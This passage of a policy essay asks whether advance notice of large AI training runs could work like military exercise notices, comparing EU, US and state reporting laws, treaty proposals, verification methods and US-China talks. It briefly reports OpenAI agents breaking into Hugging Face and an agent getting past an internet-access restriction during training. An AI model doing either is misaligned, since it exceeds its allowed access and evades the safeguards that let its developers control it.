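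The order relied on the Defense Production Act, under which a person who wilfully withholds required information can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year. The fine is very small compared with the cost of a large training run, though the threat of prison may have been a stronger deterrent.

The department had not finalized the rule by mid-November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

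The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that an order Trump signed in 2026 returns to some of the same tasks but keeps federal oversight voluntary. Developers can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" and can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly bars using these provisions to create mandatory licensing. Officials may see a model while it is still under development, but the 30-day period is tied to the model's release rather than the start of training.

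### State laws, and the duties compared

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It does not require them to announce the training run. They must publish a report on a new model by the time they release it, and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety procedures and regularly send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Those summaries could alert the office to a dangerous model before its release, but only once the model already exists.

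New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register with the state from November 2026, WXXI News reported in October. New York will learn from the registrations which companies build such models, but not when they plan to train the next one.

| Rule | Threshold | When the company reports | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Before training? |
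|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that it will | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Often, but with no fixed lead time |
| US order of 2023 and proposed rule of 2024 (revoked in 2025) | More than 10^26 FLOP | Every quarter, looking six months ahead | Commerce Department | $10,000 or a year in prison | Yes, for runs planned early enough |
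| US order of 2026 | "Covered frontier models" | Up to 30 days before release to partners | Federal government | None, because it is voluntary | No |
| California | More than 10^26 FLOP | By release; within 15 days of an incident | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York, from 2027 | More than 10^26 FLOP | By release; within 72 hours of an incident | The public and a state office | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations | No |

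Unlike commitments to give notice of military exercises, these duties carry legal penalties. A regulator can fine a company because it has legal authority over that company, but states have no such authority over one another.

The two kinds of notice also serve different purposes. The Commission wants to know whether a product is safe for people in the EU, while Southland wants to know whether Northland is about to attack. According to the Federal Register, the American reports were meant to help the government judge what American companies could supply for national defence and how well they protected their models. The government promised to keep the reports confidential, and one of its concerns was theft by foreign adversaries. By contrast, a state giving notice under the Vienna Document sends it to governments that may become its adversaries.

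The EU's rule comes closest to cross-border notice, because a foreign company may have to report to the European Commission. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The US or Chinese government could read the list, but would learn only that a model had received this classification, not when or where the next run would start.

### Proposals for notice between states

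In 2023 OpenAI and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, mention observers at military exercises as a precedent. But notice of training runs is not among the measures they list for AI:

- crisis hotlines
- sharing of information about incidents
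- documents that describe a model's uses, limits and test results
- labels that identify AI-generated content
- joint safety testing and crisis simulations
- sharing of data and test methods

Most of these measures concern models that already exist. One reason governments and companies might prefer them, according to Shoker and colleagues, is that safety research is partly separate from performance research. A company can share a safety test without helping a competitor build a better model, but announcing the date and size of its next training run would reveal something about its plans. Shoker and colleagues also doubt that outsiders can easily verify what a company writes about its own model, and note that an adversary may have reasons to overstate or understate its abilities.

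A draft treaty published with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes much further. Article IV bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 may go ahead only after the state has reported them to a new international agency. The state must give the agency all the training code and an estimate of the computation, and let its staff examine the data under supervision. Runs below 10^22 do not have to be reported.

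In practice this is closer to a licence than a notice. The run may begin if the agency does not respond within 30 days, but the agency can extend that period as often as it likes, subject to appeal. It can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Its executive council can also, by a two-thirds vote, authorise exceptions for uses such as medical technology, including for runs above the limit.

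The treaty's limits are much lower than those in existing laws. Any run large enough to require notice to the European Commission would use more than ten times the computation the treaty allows. A run on the 20,000 chips in the earlier example would reach the treaty's reporting threshold in about 21 minutes and the level at which it is banned in about 35 hours.

The agency would also keep the reports confidential, telling the other parties about a declared run only if it found a violation. It would then give them enough information to judge for themselves. Southland would therefore receive no notice of Northland's permitted runs and would have to trust that the agency had examined them. Under the Vienna Document, by contrast, every participating state receives the notice and may request an inspection.

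Daley considers an arrangement closer to exercise notice. In his example, the United States and China each agree to allow training runs above a set amount of computation only if they are declared in advance and monitored. He does not specify the threshold. Like the Vienna Document, the agreement would set no upper limit on size.

Each government would first have to require its laboratories, cloud providers and data-centre operators by law to keep records of how they used their chips, in a form that would show any tampering. A secretariat run jointly by the two countries would compare selected records with lists of chips and other evidence, and could ask for access if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and how to respond, for example by tightening inspections or suspending access to each other's markets.

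Daley uses a hypothetical agreement as an illustration. He assumes that both countries expect to keep developing AI and that neither believes a small lead would give it a lasting advantage. A country that did expect a lasting advantage would have good reason to keep its next run secret. For simplicity, he also treats the agreement as bilateral. A real one would need help from other countries with many suitable chips, because a company could otherwise move its run abroad.

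His example shows that existing laws could be useful even though they were written for other purposes. A government cannot pass on notice of a company's run unless the company has told it first. The EU requires companies to tell it about runs for models intended for its market. The United States has had no general federal requirement of this kind since January 2025, so its government would probably need a new law, or a contract with each company, before it could promise China advance notice.

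### What governments and companies have announced

The United States and China have so far agreed to hold talks on AI and to communicate about AI incidents. Washington announced a channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Axios reported. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day, according to the Express Tribune. The next exchange is due by November.

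An incident channel could help if an AI system from one country attacked computers in the other and neither government knew who had ordered it. Shoker and colleagues recommended similar hotlines in 2023, but they noted that the Chinese military had refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary during the crisis over a Chinese balloon that February. They also reported that participants in their workshop could not agree on which kinds of model behaviour should count as an incident. Notice of training would avoid this second difficulty because it would depend on whether a run exceeds an agreed amount of computation, although the two sides would still have to agree on how to count it.

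Companies have begun to announce publicly when they start and stop training. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, Axios reported, OpenAI said that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

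Anthropic, an American rival of OpenAI, announced on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a restriction on internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever these involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had added sufficient safeguards.

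Unlike a confidential report to a regulator, these announcements reached foreign governments at the same time as everyone else. But the companies chose what to disclose and when, and no agreement requires them to announce the next large run before it starts.

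## Could notice of AI training runs do what exercise notice was meant to do?

Advance notice could keep one government from misreading another's AI training run if both want to avoid surprises. It would do much less to restrain a government that hopes to gain a lasting advantage in secret. No two states are known to have tried it, so the arguments rest on how training runs work, on arithmetic and on the record of military notices.

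### Why rivals might agree to it

A large training run is hard to hide because it needs tens of thousands of advanced chips, a great deal of electricity, cooling equipment and weeks of computation. Koopmanschap and Barten find in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that satellites can reliably pick out large data centres. They also think governments could track new chips from the factory to the data centre, because so few companies make them. If a state promised to announce its largest runs and then built a big undeclared site, its rivals would have a fair chance of finding it.

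Notice could also prevent overreactions. Suppose Southland sees Northland install 100,000 chips in a new data centre. Northland may be about to train a far more capable model, or it may just need more chips to serve its customers. If Southland assumes the worst, it may rush its next model through training and cut safety tests short, and Northland may then do the same. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a similar danger among armies, which may field AI too early for fear that others will do so first.

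Daley compares what states lose from such emergency reactions with what they gain from concealment. If the losses are larger, both states do better by warning each other. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that developers feel less pressure to break a safety norm when they can see others keeping it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, recommends that governments exchange the locations of major data centres and information about their models' abilities, partly to prepare for stricter agreements.

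### Why a leader might refuse

A state that expects a decisive lead has no reason to announce its training runs in advance. Suppose, using invented figures, that announcing its next run would be worth 10 points to Northland, because Southland would not panic and would announce its own runs in return. Keeping the run secret would be worth 100 points if the surprise gave Northland a lasting advantage, and nothing otherwise. Northland does better by staying silent if it thinks the chance of a lasting advantage is above 10%, so it may refuse to announce the run even if it considers that advantage unlikely.

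Leading developers have some reason to hope for a permanent lead. Barnett writes that AI companies are racing to automate AI research, and a model that speeds up work on its successor could widen a small lead. But leads may be short. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A government that accepts this estimate should want warning of its rival's next run, unless it thinks six months is enough to make its lead permanent.

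Exercise notices partly avoid this problem, because an army that plans no attack loses little by announcing its training. But a company that trains a more capable model nearly always hopes to get ahead of its competitors, so even an honest notice gives those competitors useful information.

### What outsiders could see

A neighbour can see an army leave its barracks, but a data centre may look much the same from outside whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Daley notes that one cluster of chips may also serve permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Southland would therefore often not know that a notice was due. In the earlier example, a missing notice raised Southland's estimate of the danger sevenfold only because Southland could see the troops gathering.

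Southland would also learn less from the stated purpose of a training run than from that of an exercise. Northland would have to lie to announce an invasion as an exercise, but it could truthfully announce a commercial model, and the same model could later search Southland's computer networks for weaknesses. Southland would learn more from a list of planned safety tests, because the list would show which dangerous abilities Northland thought the model might have.

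Training runs also differ from exercises in that a finished model remains and its owner can copy it, whereas troops go home and other states can check that they have left. According to Barnett, the largest openly available models take up only about one terabyte, and ordinary training involves making many copies. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that an owner has deleted them all. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. The best argument for giving notice before training is that other states will find the model much harder to track afterwards.

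### How fast a threshold ages

The Vienna Document's numerical thresholds have stayed the same since 1992. A computation threshold would go out of date much sooner, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

At the lowest of these estimates, a model that just reaches a threshold of 10^26 FLOP this year would need about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. After three years it would need 3.7 × 10^24, less than 4% of the original amount. With a sixtyfold yearly improvement, the computation needed would fall to a tenth in under seven months.

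Some capable models have already been trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and they describe both as near the frontier in 2025. Both are also below the EU's lower threshold of 10^25.

This matters less if Southland only wants to know when Northland is training its most powerful model yet. Developers can use better methods to build a more capable model with the same amount of computation, so their largest runs may stay above a fixed threshold. But if Southland wants to know whenever anyone trains a model as dangerous as last year's best, the threshold would have to fall by two-thirds every year.

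Lowering the threshold would create other problems, because states would have to send more notices and the rules would cover smaller data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as thresholds fall, finding undeclared computers becomes unworkable sooner than tracking new chips or monitoring declared sites. States would also need a quicker way to amend the rules than the OSCE's consensus. Article IV of the draft treaty lets a technical secretariat change the thresholds, which is faster but requires governments to give up some control.

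### Computation after the main run

A threshold based on pre-training would also miss a growing part of what makes a model capable. Companies now do enough reinforcement learning to plan and pause it separately, as OpenAI did with its largest such run in August 2026. Daley notes that "reasoning" models can gain new abilities without new training when their owners let them compute for longer on each problem.

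Suppose Northland uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Neither stage reaches 10^26 alone, but together they use 1.1 × 10^26, so a rule that counts all stages would require a notice. Northland would have to send it before pre-training if it already planned the second stage. If Northland then let the finished model run ten times longer on every problem, the model's abilities might improve again, but no notice of training would be due.

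Barnett's partial answer is that if a model becomes dangerous only when run with very large amounts of computation, only large data centres could supply it, and an agreement might already cover those sites. States could then give notice of unusually large uses as well as training runs, but a company that serves millions of customers uses a great deal of computation every day. Giving notice would require distinguishing one exceptional task from ordinary business, which is harder than measuring total computation.

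### What counts as one run

States could follow the EU and add up all the computation that goes into one model, wherever it takes place. This is a clearer test than the one used for exercises, which relies on a single command, because the work produces a single model.

Applying the test would still require records from everyone involved. Daley calls the division of a run among companies or countries a problem of accounting and attribution rather than of finding a hidden site. Barnett also warns that researchers are improving methods for training one model across several places. If this continues, data centres that are each too small to matter could together carry out a run that should have required notice.

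### Would the warning come in time?

Suppose Northland has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 a second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The whole run is shorter than the 42 days' notice that states must give before an exercise.

If Northland had to give 42 days' notice, Southland would hear of the run 71 days before it ended. If notice were due only at the start, as for a snap exercise, Southland would have 29 days. If Northland could wait until two weeks after starting, Southland would have 15 days.

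More chips or better methods would shorten these periods. The table shows how long training a model of the same ability would take if efficiency improved threefold each year and every chip kept working at the same rate.

| Chips | This year | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 9.6 days | 3.2 days |
| 300,000 | 9.6 days | 3.2 days | 1.1 days |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 days | 23 hours | 8 hours |

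Under the Vienna Document, a host has up to 36 hours to admit inspectors. A million chips could finish next year's version of the run before the inspectors arrived. This case is simplified, because chips fail, very large groups of them lose some efficiency, and developers may prefer to train a stronger model for several weeks. Companies usually do further training and testing before releasing a model, which gives other states some extra time.

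Whether 71 days is enough depends on what Southland fears. It could use the time to repair weaknesses in important software, question Northland about its safety tests or start a run on chips it already has, but not to build a large data centre. If its main fear is falling behind for good, it needs to know about Northland's chips and buildings long before any run begins. Barnett's suggested exchange of data-centre locations, similar to the Vienna Document's yearly exchange of data on forces, would help more with this than notices of single runs.

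Discovering an unannounced run after it has finished is much less useful. Daley writes that an agreement that detects a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He therefore wants the other side to receive evidence during training, with a quick procedure for challenging anything suspicious.

### Why better monitoring also exposes secrets

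In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit doubtful sites, where they might also have spied. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. The lessons Daley draws for AI are that a government cannot use instruments to determine how much doubt it should accept, and that a method that reduces doubt may also reveal secrets.

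Inspectors checking the size of a declared run may want to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what work they are doing. A rival could use the same facts to learn how quickly the host can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work. Coe and Vaynman found this conflict between reassurance and exposure in arms control generally.

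Daley compares a missile silo with a fermentation tank. A silo is large, fixed and built for one purpose, whereas a tank may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A data centre is large like a silo but has many uses like a tank, so counting its chips would not reveal what they are computing.

Daley expects these difficulties to reinforce one another. A host that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves its rival unsure whether the host is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's government then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the host's fear. Better analysis does not solve the problem, because software that can find an undeclared run in the data may also work out a laboratory's schedule from the same data. The host must also consider what a future AI system could learn from data that its rival stores today.

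This argument applies more strongly to detailed monitoring than to notice alone. A message giving a run's dates and approximate size reveals something about a company's plans but little about its methods. States could begin with such messages and accept that they could check them only roughly. The messages would then resemble the notices given under the Final Act, which states mostly sent when they had little to hide.

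States have sometimes accepted intrusive checks despite deep distrust. Barnett cites the START treaties between Washington and Moscow as an example. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a "START for AI" could use similar methods, such as privacy-preserving equipment and outside auditors. The precedent gives some reason to think that states could find the political will, but it is harder to distinguish training from other uses of the same chips than to distinguish missiles from civilian goods.

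### Technical replies and their limits

Daley's answer is a requirement he calls "filterability". Monitors should be able to confirm that a state is complying without receiving its other secrets, and the state should be able to check what they collected and kept. He cites an experiment that reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but says it does not prove the method would work against a hostile state.

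*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to postpone disclosure. The verifier captures the traffic entering and leaving a data centre and stores a timestamped, coded fingerprint of it. If doubts arise later, the operator has to show that its declared work accounts for the recorded traffic. This could reveal undeclared work at a known data centre, but it cannot find an undeclared data centre or establish whether declared work is permitted.

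Another possible check is to measure the electricity a chip uses. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the current drawn by an NVIDIA H200 chip while it trained models, ran finished models and did unrelated work. Such a check would not require the operator to hand over its model or code. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected that a chip's work would be difficult to identify from its power use if a well-resourced state was trying to deceive the monitors.

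Scher and Thiergart also describe repeating part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. They call such a site "a tall order". Another method would be to attach a secure processor to each AI chip to record evidence of the chip's work. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought developers could probably design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. In August 2026, Barnett wrote that monitoring mechanisms still had to advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states.

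Until these methods are ready, states could send more inspectors. Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often replace missing technology, but it would bring back the risk of spying that the technology is meant to reduce. Scher and colleagues, whose draft agreement gives inspectors continuous access to chips at first, acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

### Observers, inspections and demands for explanation

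A full counterpart to the Vienna Document would need more than notices:

| Military measure | Counterpart for training runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly data on forces | A list of large data centres and their chips | Governments may leave out military sites |
| Observation | Invited experts follow a run and its safety tests | The host decides what they see |
| Inspection | A visit at short notice to compare chips and records with the notice | A short run may finish first |
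| Demand for explanation | Written questions with a deadline for replying | The other state can refuse to answer |

Invited observers would need to see records of the computation and the results of tests at agreed points in the run, because they would learn little from looking at rows of machines. A company might be more willing to show them safety tests than its training methods, and the tests are also what a worried rival would most want to see.

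*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that inspections are practical now, but that they take a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. Lamberth and Scharre add in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a state can change its military AI software as soon as the inspectors leave. It cannot replace an armoured division as quickly. Inspectors would therefore need reliable records from before and after their visit, or equipment that stays at the site.

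The procedure for demanding an explanation would be the easiest to set up, because it needs no new technology. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from an American think tank, includes procedures for reporting AI incidents and consulting about them afterwards. For training runs, states would need to be able to ask before anything had gone wrong, as Chapter III of the Vienna Document allows for unusual military activity. The agreement could copy Chapter III's 48-hour deadline for replies, which would leave most of a 29-day run for further questions.

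A channel is useful only if both sides answer. logogram notes in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that China did not use a military telephone link with Washington when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. Russia's empty reply to Ukraine in February 2022 showed that even a written procedure with a deadline cannot force a state to explain itself.

The United States and China have not gone beyond the idea of a channel for AI incidents. Before their leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the agreement would define an "incident" and who would answer on each side. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said Trump's confidence in America's lead made it easier for him to approve talks. But Chan thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very,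 very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

At the summit, the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that they also promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

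Even a willing government might be unable to answer quickly. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* ("What an AI safety channel should include") that leading companies in both countries do not supply what such a channel would need. The main American agency that tests AI models has a yearly budget of $15 million, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. The Chinese government has broad powers over its technology companies but divides AI supervision among several bodies. If Southland's questions arrived on the first day of a 29-day run, a government in this position might spend much of the run finding the answers.
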